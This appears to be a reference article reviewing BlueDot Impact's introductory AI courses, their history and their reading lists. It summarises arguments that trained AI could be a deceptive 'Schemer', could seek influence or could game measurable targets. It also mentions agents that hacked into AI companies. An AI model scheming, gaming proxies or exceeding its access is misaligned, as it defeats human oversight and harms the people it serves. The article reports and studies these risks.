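# BlueDot Impact's introductory courses on transformative AI: "Intro to Transformative AI" and "The Future of AI"

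## What is the course, and why does it have two names?

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses on biosecurity and the risks of advanced AI. Two of its short courses have introduced transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. "Intro to Transformative AI" first ran in December 2024. It took five days, and participants had to apply and discussed the material in small groups led by a facilitator. "The Future of AI" was online by June 2025. Anyone can take it alone without applying, and the version current in December 2026 takes about 90 minutes.

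The two names belong to two courses, each with its own format and syllabus. They are easily confused because both come from BlueDot and introduce the same broad subject, and the newer one stayed on BlueDot's course list after the older one had dropped off it. Outside listings have added to the confusion. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, a website that lists jobs and courses for people who want to work on large global problems, advertised a "self-paced format" in its listing *Intro to Transformative AI*, though that course ran in scheduled groups. Its listing *The Future of AI Course* promised "expert-led sessions", though people study that course alone.

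### Where BlueDot came from

BlueDot began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. It is unrelated to the Canadian company BlueDot, which tracks infectious diseases. Co-founder Jamie Bernardi described the early period more fully in *Jamie Bernardi* (2023), an article for the magazine of his old Cambridge college. He had studied physics and worked as a machine learning engineer, and had taken four years to reach the front of the AI safety field. He thought other people needed a faster way in. He met his co-founders, Will Saunter and Dewi Erwan, in Cambridge. Erwan had been executive director of Effective Altruism Cambridge, according to Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good.

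The founders already had trial versions of courses on several global problems, and the AI safety course needed someone to run it. Bernardi took it on in 2021, planning to continue his own research alongside it. Demand grew quickly, and the courses became his main work. The three founded BlueDot in August 2022 with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation.

In its founding announcement, BlueDot Impact argued that many people with the right skills already want to work on important problems but hesitate to change careers. The founders expected more of them to make the change if they studied a field together over a sustained period and saw what jobs exist in it. The five-day course kept the group but shortened the period to a working week, while the self-paced course has no scheduled group.

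BlueDot Impact has reworded its mission several times. In 2023 Bernardi described it as empowering "driven individuals to solve the world's most pressing but neglected problems", which was broad enough for almost any cause, and one of the earliest courses was about alternative proteins. By late 2026 the mission was to build "the workforce that protects humanity", with courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity.

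The courses have also changed brand. The first AI courses were called "AGI Safety Fundamentals". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* describes eight weeks of reading and group discussion from February 2023, followed by a four-week project, at around four hours a week. The total was nearly 50 hours, about three times the length of the later five-day course.

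The brand then became "AI Safety Fundamentals", with its own website. Its *What is AI Safety?* defined the subject as developing technologies and governance measures that prevent harm from AI systems, and described the courses as mainly a way to help researchers and policymakers prevent catastrophes. "Intro to Transformative AI" began under this brand, so an "AI Safety Fundamentals" course of that name is the same five-day course.

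### What "transformative AI" means

The best-known definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 described it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Transformative AI*, on the online forum LessWrong, distinguishes this term, which is defined by an AI's effects, from AGI, which is defined by what a system can do.

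*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) describes a scenario in which many separate AI services do most of the tasks in the economy. Together they could transform society as thoroughly as a general intelligence could, though none of them would be one. The paper also notes that someone might question whether human-level AI would by itself have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution.

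They mainly objected that the word "transformative" had become too loose. Consulting firms and the White House were already using it for AI's effects on banks and offices, and even the careful definitions left open what would count as a radical change. They proposed that a change must at least be "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could undo it, whatever will, knowledge and resources it had. They separated changes above that minimum into three levels by how broad and how extreme they are.

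- **Narrowly transformative AI** irreversibly changes one domain. Their historical example is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare.
- **Transformative AI** changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. One sign of it would be a rise in productivity across the whole economy.
- **Radically transformative AI** shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the industrial revolution did.

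The labels can mislead, because Karnofsky's industrial-revolution standard matches the top level in this scheme, while the level called simply "transformative AI" is much less dramatic. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that existing AI might already be enough for the lowest level if people used it more widely, for example in surveillance or in swarms of armed drones. To illustrate the top level, they plotted world economic output and war-making capacity over about four thousand years. Both curves turn sharply upwards at the industrial revolution, and no single later technology had so broad an effect on such measures.

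BlueDot has taught this scheme through BlueDot Narrated, its podcast of course readings, which includes a recording of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's paper and a summary of the three levels. A learner who read only this paper could conclude that AI with an impact like electricity's would count as transformative, but people in AI safety usually use Karnofsky's definition.

### The order of events

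BlueDot Impact announced the course on 22 November 2024 in *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course*. The course would run from 2 to 6 December, for three hours a day, with 20 places. Participants would meet in small cohorts, which are groups that BlueDot admits together and that meet for scheduled discussions.

BlueDot offered the course more than once. BlueDot Impact's *5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* later advertised "20 spots available per course", without dates. In April 2025, BlueDot was still taking rolling applications through the AI Safety Fundamentals website, where BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI* said the course aimed to give people the knowledge and contacts to start contributing to AI safety.

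The self-paced course had appeared by 1 June 2025. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *The Future of AI Course* announced it as a free two-hour course for people with no technical background. The best evidence that BlueDot considered "The Future of AI" and "Intro to TAI" separate courses is the entry rules for an online event, BlueDot Impact's *Future of AI Community Launch*. Attendees had to have finished "The Future of AI" or been accepted at some point to another BlueDot course, such as "Intro to TAI". BlueDot probably wouldn't have listed "Intro to TAI" as another course if the two were the same course under different titles.

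BlueDot also closed its separate course websites and moved everything to bluedot.org. In an undated post written after "The Future of AI" had launched, BlueDot Impact explained that having several sites had split the work of its technical staff, and that many students were taking both AI and biosecurity courses. The five-day course also got a page on the new site. The Opportunities Board still listed *Intro to Transformative AI* in July 2025, so both introductions were at least nominally on offer for a while.

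By then BlueDot was planning something larger. In December 2024 the AI company OpenAI had announced o3, a model whose results in coding and mathematics surprised many experts, and BlueDot concluded that its existing courses were not comprehensive enough for the pace of progress. After more than 50 interviews with people in the field, BlueDot Impact published a plan for courses at three levels:

1. "The Future of AI" as the starter, open to everyone.
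2. Four parallel foundation courses, one of them AGI Strategy, which BlueDot then intended for leaders and entrepreneurs.
3. Intensive programmes on particular problems.

The plan did not include the five-day course. AGI Strategy was still "upcoming" then, and by 15 September 2025 the Into AI Safety podcast episode *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025) was recommending it.

In a guide for local groups that want to run their own versions of its courses, BlueDot Impact (2026) said it ran four facilitated courses: AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity. In mid-2026 it listed those four, a project course for technical participants, and "The Future of AI". Neither list included "Intro to Transformative AI".

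The web page for BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI* stayed online after the course ended, and in May 2026 it still invited applications for 20 places. The invitation is probably a leftover, because its wording is the same as in April 2025 and BlueDot counts only four facilitated courses, of which this would be a fifth.

### Did another course replace it?

BlueDot seems never to have explained why the five-day course ended. None of its 2026 blog posts announces the end of the course in its title, whether among those from the early months listed in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) or those published from April to November. Any claim that one course succeeded another is therefore an inference from dates and formats, and there are two candidates.

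| | Intro to Transformative AI | The Future of AI | AGI Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 15 hours over 5 days | 90 minutes (earlier 2 hours) | 25 hours over 5 days or 5 weeks |
| Setting | Small group with a facilitator | Alone, online | Group of about 8 with a facilitator |
| Entry | By application, 20 places | Open to anyone | By application |
| Earliest known date | December 2024 | June 2025 | September 2025 |
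| On the mid-2026 list | No | Yes | Yes |

*The Future of AI* may have replaced *Intro to Transformative AI*. It is the only introductory course in BlueDot's 2025 plan, and in December 2026 it was still for "anyone new to AI". But the two courses overlapped in mid-2025, which would be odd if BlueDot had built one to replace the other. *The Future of AI* is also a poor substitute, since it offers 90 minutes of working alone instead of a week of discussion.

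AGI Strategy looks much more like the old course. People can take it in five days and meet in small groups with a facilitator, and the stated aim is again to prepare them to contribute. The timing also fits, since AGI Strategy arrived within about two months of when the five-day course last appeared in outside listings. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* now presents the course as the usual first step: "Most people start here".

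It is harder to get into than that phrase might suggest. BlueDot describes it as suited to people who are new to working on AI safety but have already thought hard about the subject, and it rejects more than half of applications, according to *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?*

Most likely, AGI Strategy took over the old course's role as an intensive week with other people, and "The Future of AI" took over its role as a first introduction. In December 2024 a beginner could apply to spend 15 hours in a discussion group, but the mid-2026 list has nothing between a two-hour course and a 25-hour one. BlueDot has since tried at least one other short format, a four-day experiment called Context Week, which it wrote up in September 2026.

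## What did the five-day course teach?

BlueDot Impact divided "Intro to Transformative AI" into five units: how AI systems work, what people are building and why, what AI could do for the world, what could go wrong, and how to contribute to AI safety. Each unit had readings and exercises, and participants discussed the material in their cohorts.

The reading times BlueDot gave for every unit show roughly how much of the 15 hours remained for exercises and discussion, assuming that a cohort took one unit a day.

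| Unit | Core readings | Listed reading time | Left of three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How AI systems work | 4 | 1 h 50 min | 1 h 10 min |
| 2. What AI systems are people building and why? | 6 | 1 h 20 min | 1 h 40 min |
| 3. The promise of AI | 5 | 1 h 20 min | 1 h 40 min |
| 4. The risks of AI | 4 | 1 h 20 min | 1 h 40 min |
| 5. Contributing to AI safety | 6 | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 50 min |
| Total | 25 | 7 h | 8 h |

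Reading therefore took a little under half the week, though the listed times look too short. Unit 3 allows 80 minutes for five pieces, one of which takes most people about an hour, so participants presumably read extracts.

The list still on BlueDot's website is also slightly newer than the course's first run in December 2024, because it includes "Prophecies of the Flood", which the business professor Ethan Mollick published in January 2025. Several readings contain predictions about AI that people can now check.

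### How AI systems work

The core list in *Unit 1* of BlueDot Impact's five-day course has two introductions to large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), a beginner's guide to how AI learns, and a policy paper by Ben Buchanan. All four also appear in *Unit 1* of BlueDot's longer course on AI governance, so newcomers on the five-day course got BlueDot's standard introductory material rather than a simplified version.

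Buchanan wrote *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020) for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. It was meant for policymakers who needed to understand AI without learning to build it, and he explained it to them in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The "triad" is data, algorithms and computing power. He contrasted machine learning with the older approach of expert systems, in which people write down what they know in a form a computer can process. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied heavily on what grandmasters had told its programmers.

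Buchanan's example of the triad is OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They designed an algorithm with around 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict the next word in a sentence. Then they ran it on powerful computers for days while it adjusted the parameters. Buchanan put the work at "quadrillions of calculations", but an estimate in one of the unit 2 readings is much higher, at about 3 × 10²³, or 300 million quadrillion.

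The triad is useful in policy because it breaks a vague subject into parts that governments can try to influence. CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* applies it to the US-China rivalry. Buchanan later advised the Biden White House. In a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said that the central role of computing power had been a hypothesis he couldn't prove to anyone in 2021, and that it had come true. He was judging his own prediction, but the next unit's main reading depends on the same idea.

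### What people are building, and how fast

Unit 2 covered why AI was improving and where it was heading. The core list in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* includes Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's paper on what counts as transformative AI, a demonstration of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions), and a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

Aschenbrenner published *From GPT-4 to AGI* in June 2024 as the first chapter of his series Situational Awareness. He argued that by 2027 it was "strikingly plausible" that AI models could do the work of an AI researcher. His method was to count orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about three. He counted growth in two things between GPT-4, released in 2023, and the end of 2027:

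- **Computing power** used to train the largest models would grow by 2 to 3 OOMs.
- **Algorithms** would become more efficient by 1 to 3 OOMs, most likely 2. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the computing power for the same result counts as one OOM.

The factors multiply, so their OOMs add up to a total of 3 to 6. Aschenbrenner's best guess was about 5, or a factor of 100,000 in what he calls effective compute.

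That best guess is a little high. The middle of his range for computing power is 2.5 OOMs, and adding his central estimate of 2 for algorithms gives 4.5, or a factor of about 32,000. His long-run trends, half an OOM a year for each input, give 4 OOMs over four years, or a factor of 10,000. Reaching 5 OOMs with his central estimate for algorithms would require a computing cluster costing over $100 billion. He considered that plausible, but thought a cluster costing tens of billions very likely.

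Aschenbrenner used this total to forecast ability by comparison with past progress. He estimated that 4.5 to 6 OOMs separated GPT-4 from GPT-2, the 2019 model, and wrote that models had gone from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in that time. He reasoned that another jump of the same size should lead to something like an expert. This is the weakest step in the argument, as he partly admitted by calling the comparison with human intelligence "difficult and flawed". The trends in computing power and efficiency are measurable, but the next five OOMs may not increase ability as much as the last five did.

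He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. One such change is letting a model work through a mathematics problem in steps instead of answering at once. On a set of agent tasks run by the testing organisation METR, the basic GPT-4 scored 5%, and better training and tools raised that to nearly 40%.

He thought a shortage of data was the main threat to the forecast. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a large public crawl of the web held perhaps 30 trillion after a simple removal of duplicates. He guessed that the companies would find ways to learn more from less text, but he saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall.

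It didn't stall, and public figures up to mid-2025 roughly fitted his trends, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models had used somewhat less computing power than he projected. In 2024 he listed "they can't use a computer" among the limits of AI models, but they now can. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by January 2026 AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. Programming is only part of an AI researcher's job, and his forecast still has a year to run.

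### The promise of AI

The best-known reading in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei mostly talks about AI's risks, but he wrote this essay to describe what could go right. He imagined AI that amounted to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked what it could achieve in five to ten years.

Amodei's answer depends on what else is scarce. More pilots don't help an air force that is short of planes, just as a cleverer scientist is little help to a laboratory waiting for cells to grow. In biology, he listed slow experiments, poor data, the complexity of living things, and the bureaucracy of clinical trials as obstacles. He still predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

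He based this on how biology has advanced so far. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress. The same few people make many of these discoveries, which often come later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Amodei concluded that a shortage of talent limits progress and that much more talent could raise the rate of discovery tenfold. He doubted that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

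Amodei's essay is more careful than its reputation suggests. He was less confident that AI would reduce poverty, and he saw "no strong reason" to think it would favour democracy or peace.

The journalist Kelsey Piper described similar hopes in *The costs of caution* (2023), a reply to a man who had asked supporters of a pause in AI development to think of people with terminal illnesses. About 150,000 people die every day, she wrote, and better medicine could in principle prevent nearly all of those deaths. If AI could do the work of scientists, the world might go from tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers to hundreds of millions, and a cure for cancer expected in 2200 might arrive within years. Piper still wanted to slow down because she thought the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe was too high, but she wanted others on her side to admit that people would die because of the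 delay, perhaps including her own grandparents.

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, which republished the post, pointed out that scientists designed the COVID vaccines very quickly and that most of the delay came from testing, manufacturing and distribution. Another commenter replied that even if a cure took years to reach patients, it could still come more than a century early. Another objection is that effective treatments already exist for many diseases, but people die because they can't pay for them.

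So far the evidence doesn't settle much. Amodei had thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 Axios reported that he expected it within a year or two. In March, in *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*, Piper (2026) found obvious gains in coding and data analysis but asked where the promised scientific gains were. A widely shared paper claiming that AI tools helped scientists at one company discover 44% more materials turned out to be a fraud. But Amodei's prediction is about the decade after powerful AI arrives, so slow progress in medicine before it arrives doesn't refute the prediction.

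Two of the five core readings on AI's benefits were by people who run AI companies. One was "Moore's Law for Everything", by OpenAI's Sam Altman.

### The risks of AI

Unit 4 covered a wide range of harms, but mostly in one document. *What risks does AI pose?*, by BlueDot Impact staff member Adam Jones, runs from discrimination, disinformation and the exploitation of workers to bioterrorism, war and the loss of human control over AI. Two other core readings in the unit explain how that loss of control might happen.

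In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) asks the reader to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are "Saints", who want what is best for the child. "Sycophants" want the child's approval and will do harmful things to keep it. "Schemers" have their own plans and behave well until they get the job. The child can interview and test the candidates, but they all know how to give impressive answers.

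Developers of advanced AI could end up in the child's position. Deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, adjusts a model until its outputs score well. The score depends on what the model does, so the developer can't use it to learn why the model does it. In *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, a podcast interview about the same idea, Cotra explained that all three types could produce the same output during training and then act very differently in the real world.

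The analogy is an argument that training can't rule out Schemers. It doesn't show that they are likely, and people who accept it can disagree about how likely they are. A developer also has options the child lacks, such as examining a model's internal workings.

Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019) describes two ways AI could go wrong without a sudden robot uprising. The first is gradual, and it arises because it is easier to train AI to improve something measurable than to achieve what people actually want. A police force, for example, might get AI that lowers the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer. As such systems take over more of the economy and government, the figures keep improving while people lose the ability to notice or correct what is going wrong. In the second scenario, training unintentionally produces systems that seek influence, because doing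 so is a good way to score well. These systems cooperate as long as it benefits them, and then a crisis, such as a war or a natural disaster, sets off failures in many of them at once.

These systems closely resemble Cotra's Schemers. Christiano's gradual scenario differs because it requires only bad targets and a great deal of automation, not deception.

### Contributing to AI safety

The last unit was about careers. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* lists guides to technical and policy work, a job board run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and an essay on why it is easier to be the best at a combination of skills than at a single one. The unit had no core reading on whether AI safety work succeeds, or which kinds do.

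The unit also included a text written for the course, *Beyond the Intro to Transformative AI course* (Ang, 2024). It described two routes, one into technical research on making AI do what people intend and one into policy, and suggested who might suit each. Technical applicants, for example, were expected to have a strong engineering background or something close to it. The text ended by inviting readers to apply for BlueDot's advanced courses.

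The course has dated quickly. Li-Lian Ang, who worked at BlueDot, wrote that Altman expected AGI by 2025, but that year ended without agreement that AGI had arrived. She also told participants that AI had "beaten humans on all benchmarks", which was an exaggeration in November 2024. Aschenbrenner's chapter from unit 2 reported that an AI agent had a success rate of 14 to 23% on a test of real software problems.

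BlueDot shows little of the exercises publicly, and the exercise pages for units 1 and 2 give headings without questions. At the end of unit 5, BlueDot told participants to share their reflections with their networks, because these "aren't going to achieve much sitting in an exercise box". Participants could then collect a certificate.

### How balanced was the reading list?

The core readings differ much more on whether powerful AI would be good for the world than on whether it is coming. Piper pointed out in *The costs of caution* that AI's optimists and pessimists both believe machines may become able to do everything people can. Units 3 and 4 therefore gave participants plenty to debate but little that challenged this belief.

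The clearest challenge to it was an optional reading in unit 2, "Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve" (2023), by Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang. They argue that the tasks that are hardest for AI will limit its effect on the economy. When machines made farming far more productive, farming shrank as a share of the economy, and further growth depended on other sectors. The same could happen with AI if it automates office work but not physical work or work that depends on unwritten know-how. They add that regulation and slow-changing organisations could hold AI back even where it works well.

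Progress since 2023 has weakened their technical argument, especially about programming. Their economic argument has held up better because it allows that even very capable AI could take a long time to change ordinary life. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter that treats AI as transformative without expecting superintelligence, takes a related position and is also missing from the core list.

People who read only the core list would still have come across some doubts. Aschenbrenner discussed the shortage of data at length and Amodei was frank about bottlenecks, but both explained why they expected AI to overcome these problems. The core list also left out a survey of 2,778 AI researchers' views, which was optional reading in unit 4.

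A facilitator could have made up for some of this in discussion. The participants were less likely to, because BlueDot Impact advertised the course as a chance to debate with "others passionate about ensuring AI benefits humanity", and people who thought the subject was exaggerated had little reason to apply.

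## What does the self-paced course teach, and how does it work?

"The Future of AI" has no facilitator or cohort with whom learners can discuss their doubts or argue. BlueDot's own wording therefore matters more than in the five-day course, where many readings came from outside writers and a group discussed them every day.

### Taking the course

Learners can start at once without applying, and BlueDot Impact says they only need to be able to use a web browser. The lessons combine text and videos with demonstrations that let people try AI systems in the browser. They also include prompts for reflecting on the material. BlueDot advertises "discussion prompts" too, although the course has no scheduled discussions. The website saves learners' progress, so they can finish in one sitting or over several.

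Learners can get a certificate at the end. In the older version, they had to complete every exercise first, and BlueDot Impact's *Your AI Safety Action Plan*, the closing lesson, encouraged them to share the certificate on social media. BlueDot calls the certificate "industry-recognized" and tells learners it will show that they understand AI's "current capabilities and future trajectory".

BlueDot Impact describes its certificates more modestly in a summary of the whole organisation, calling them publicly shareable records of course completion. Completion is about all that this course's certificate can prove. BlueDot mentions no exam or grade for the course, and it names no employer or professional body that recognises the certificate. An employer can infer from it that the holder probably spent an hour or two on the subject and did some exercises, but not that they understand where AI is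 going, since experts disagree about that.

### From two hours to 90 minutes

When the course was new in 2025, Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed five things that people would learn:

1. How current AI systems work, with demonstrations to try.
2. Why very powerful AI could arrive this decade.
3. How it would affect their work and daily lives.
4. The main opportunities and risks.
5. How they could take part in shaping AI's development.

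BlueDot still listed the course as two hours long in mid-2026 but had cut that to 90 minutes by December. The older lesson list in BlueDot Impact's *Future of AI* has 21 entries, and the newer one has 17. If the older list belongs to the two-hour version, both versions average between five and six minutes a lesson. Both lists have four units on the same themes.

| Unit | Older lessons | Newer lessons |
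|---|---|---|
| 1. AI today | What the most powerful systems can do; the speed of progress; what agency looks like; how AI systems work | What's already possible; the pace of progress; from tools to agents |
| 2. AGI | What AGI is; the Vending-Bench evaluation; how AGI could get built; AI agents at work; teaching AI the next action | What AGI is; Vending-Bench; building AGI and beyond; the huge bet on AGI |
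| 3. Effects | Why AGI matters; benefits; risks; terrorism; authoritarianism; loss of control; summary | The same seven |
| 4. Taking part | Three ways to contribute; careers; advocacy; donations; an action plan | You can make a difference; how BlueDot's courses work; getting started |

BlueDot's most important cut is the lesson on how AI systems work. This was the first thing it promised to teach in 2025, and the five-day course spent a whole unit on it. BlueDot may explain some of it under "Building AGI and beyond". But arguments like Cotra's about losing control of AI depend on how developers train it, so a beginner who reaches the lesson on loss of control without knowing how training works has to accept largely on trust that the danger is real.

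The last unit has also changed. The older version had three lessons on ways to help: working in the field, advocating for regulation, and donating to AI safety organisations. People could do the last two without changing jobs. Those lessons are gone from the newer version, and one of their replacements explains BlueDot's own courses.

The third unit kept its lessons: one on benefits, one on risks, and separate ones on terrorism, authoritarianism and loss of control. The five-day course gave the benefits and risks of AI a unit each, with equal reading time. It also covered a wider range of risks, including discrimination and the exploitation of workers. Neither version of the self-paced course has a separate lesson on AI's effects on jobs and daily life, one of the five promises of 2025.

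Both versions use Vending-Bench to show how researchers measure progress towards AGI. In this test, which the company Andon Labs published in 2025, an AI agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. It has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee, and its score is how much the business is worth at the end. Each step is easy, but acting sensibly over a long period is hard. In the original experiments, even the strongest models sometimes lost track of their deliveries and never recovered. The test suits a beginners' course because success is easy to understand, though running a simulated business is only a small part of what people mean by AGI.

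### The opening lesson

BlueDot Impact's *What's already possible*, the first lesson in the late-2026 version, opens by contrasting two OpenAI announcements and comments that the world "is in a crazy place". In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, and BlueDot sums up the breakthrough as an AI that "had formed a coherent sentence". In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

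BlueDot then asks a series of questions about jobs, science, and how people could benefit from powerful AI while keeping control of it. It tells readers who already think this is "the problem of our time" but don't know what to do about it that the course is the place to start. The rest of the lesson describes what the most advanced AI can do, under three headings.

**Mathematics** comes first. BlueDot reports that less than a month after Navier–Stokes, OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems in fields including number theory, geometry and theoretical computer science. OpenAI says the average solution took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot. AI also made "substantial progress" on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said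 that for a human it would be "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics.

**Software** is the second area. BlueDot writes that AI is fast becoming superhuman at turning a short specification into a finished product, and that some of these products would have taken skilled people hundreds of hours a few years ago. It gives three kinds of example:

- Free versions of Adobe's five main programs, including Photoshop and Premiere Pro. The AI observed how the programs behave and wrote a specification from that, without seeing the original code.
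- Tools that AI companies use internally to try out research ideas and find more efficient ways to train models.
- Three-dimensional games and scenes made from scratch, such as a Spider-Man game with swinging and combat.

**Agents** are the third. BlueDot explains that developers have trained language models to pursue goals, so the models now observe their surroundings, choose actions and coordinate with other agents. Some work as personal assistants around the clock, and others carry out large technical projects inside AI companies. The lesson ends with a July 2026 incident in which AI agents hacked into OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company.

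This is a vivid introduction for a beginner, and it mostly describes things that have happened rather than forecasts. But its examples are mostly successes. The game and the architectural scene come from posts by two social media accounts, and people tend to post the attempts that worked. BlueDot includes one failure, which is frightening but also shows how capable the agents were, and it gives no example of AI getting something easy wrong.

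### How accurate is it?

The passage on the Navier–Stokes equations is largely accurate. The equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down because some quantity becomes infinite, and OpenAI's agents showed that it can. BlueDot says the problem is 90 years old, which fits, since the French mathematician Jean Leray raised the question in 1934. Calling it a "conjecture" is imprecise, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, would have accepted a proof either way.

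BlueDot is also right that the work took "just a few days". According to OpenAI's timeline, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents found their answer on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started. It took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verify it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* confirms the figure of 10,000 agents.

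Quanta also reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone partly because mathematicians and AI models worked together to produce the paper. BlueDot doesn't mention the mathematicians, so a beginner who reads only that "an AI had solved" the problem would think the AI worked more independently than it did.

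BlueDot also leaves out the cost, which OpenAI's executives put in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). BlueDot gives the much smaller average for the 700 later solutions, so a learner could easily conclude that results like Navier–Stokes are cheap. OpenAI had also set its agents to work on every other open Millennium Prize problem and a few problems besides. By its own figures, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens of text, roughly 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes and the rest on the other problems.

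The announcement also set off a dispute over credit. OpenAI began its attempt after its researchers heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved, and Axios reported that the affair raised doubts about whether mathematicians could safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. A 90-minute course can't cover everything, but the dispute would have suited a course about AI's effects on society because it shows that a scientific breakthrough can immediately create a problem for researchers in that field.

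The description of GPT-2 is less accurate, because BlueDot understates the model by treating a single coherent sentence as the breakthrough. OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in February 2019 as a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and its best-known sample was a whole news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Its text often wandered off the subject, though, and OpenAI had picked that sample from several attempts. Progress since GPT-2 has been so large that an accurate description would have shown the contrast just as well.

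BlueDot is right that AI-written copies of Adobe's programs exist. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (2026) described such copies as mostly functional and in a legal grey area. BlueDot's detail about not seeing the original code matters legally because copyright protects a program's code but not what the program does. The lesson doesn't explain this, so most beginners will miss why the detail matters.

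BlueDot says AI is automating a growing share of the research inside AI companies. This is true of programming, but it is less clear how much it speeds up progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI development, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

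The passage on the Riemann hypothesis is out of date. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The community that maintains Lean certified the proof the next day. BlueDot can't have written the passage before OpenAI released its 700 solutions, so "substantial progress" was a fair description for about two months at most. Kontorovich's remark about a Fields Medal refers to a partial result that AI has since surpassed.

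Unlike the mistake about GPT-2, this one understates what AI has done. It is easy to fix by adding a sentence, because the self-paced course is mostly BlueDot's own text, whereas the five-day course relied on essays that BlueDot couldn't rewrite. But the course will need regular updates, and a lesson built around the latest results needs them far more often than one about how AI works.

### The quotations on the course page

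The page for the two-hour version of the course had one quotation, from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The current page has three, under the heading "What leaders are saying". Each links to a source but has no date, and the quotations are older than a reader might guess.

BlueDot quotes **Amodei** as predicting that AI "could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027". The quotation is a journalist's summary, nearly word for word the headline of a January 2025 Ars Technica article about an interview he gave to the *Wall Street Journal* in Davos. It omits most of the uncertainty he expressed in the interview, where he said he didn't know whether this would happen by 2027 and thought it might take longer, though not much longer.

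**Demis Hassabis**, the head of Google DeepMind, compared the risks of AI with climate change when he spoke to the *Guardian* in October 2023, shortly before the British government held the first international summit on AI safety. He argued for international oversight, which he thought could begin with something like the UN's panel of climate scientists.

**Ursula von der Leyen**, the president of the European Commission, warns of AI's "real threats" and of a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. The quotation seems to join two passages from her September 2023 State of the Union speech, with "while" added in brackets. Just before the warning, she listed what AI could do for healthcare, productivity and the climate. She also proposed a global panel on AI's risks and benefits.

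None of the three quotations is seriously misleading about what the speaker believes. But only Amodei's is about when powerful AI will arrive, and it is the one BlueDot has made sound most certain. Two of the three speakers also run companies trying to build such AI. There are no quotations from people who doubt that it is close, or from learners, who don't seem to have reviewed the course publicly either.

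### Does it present doubts about AGI?

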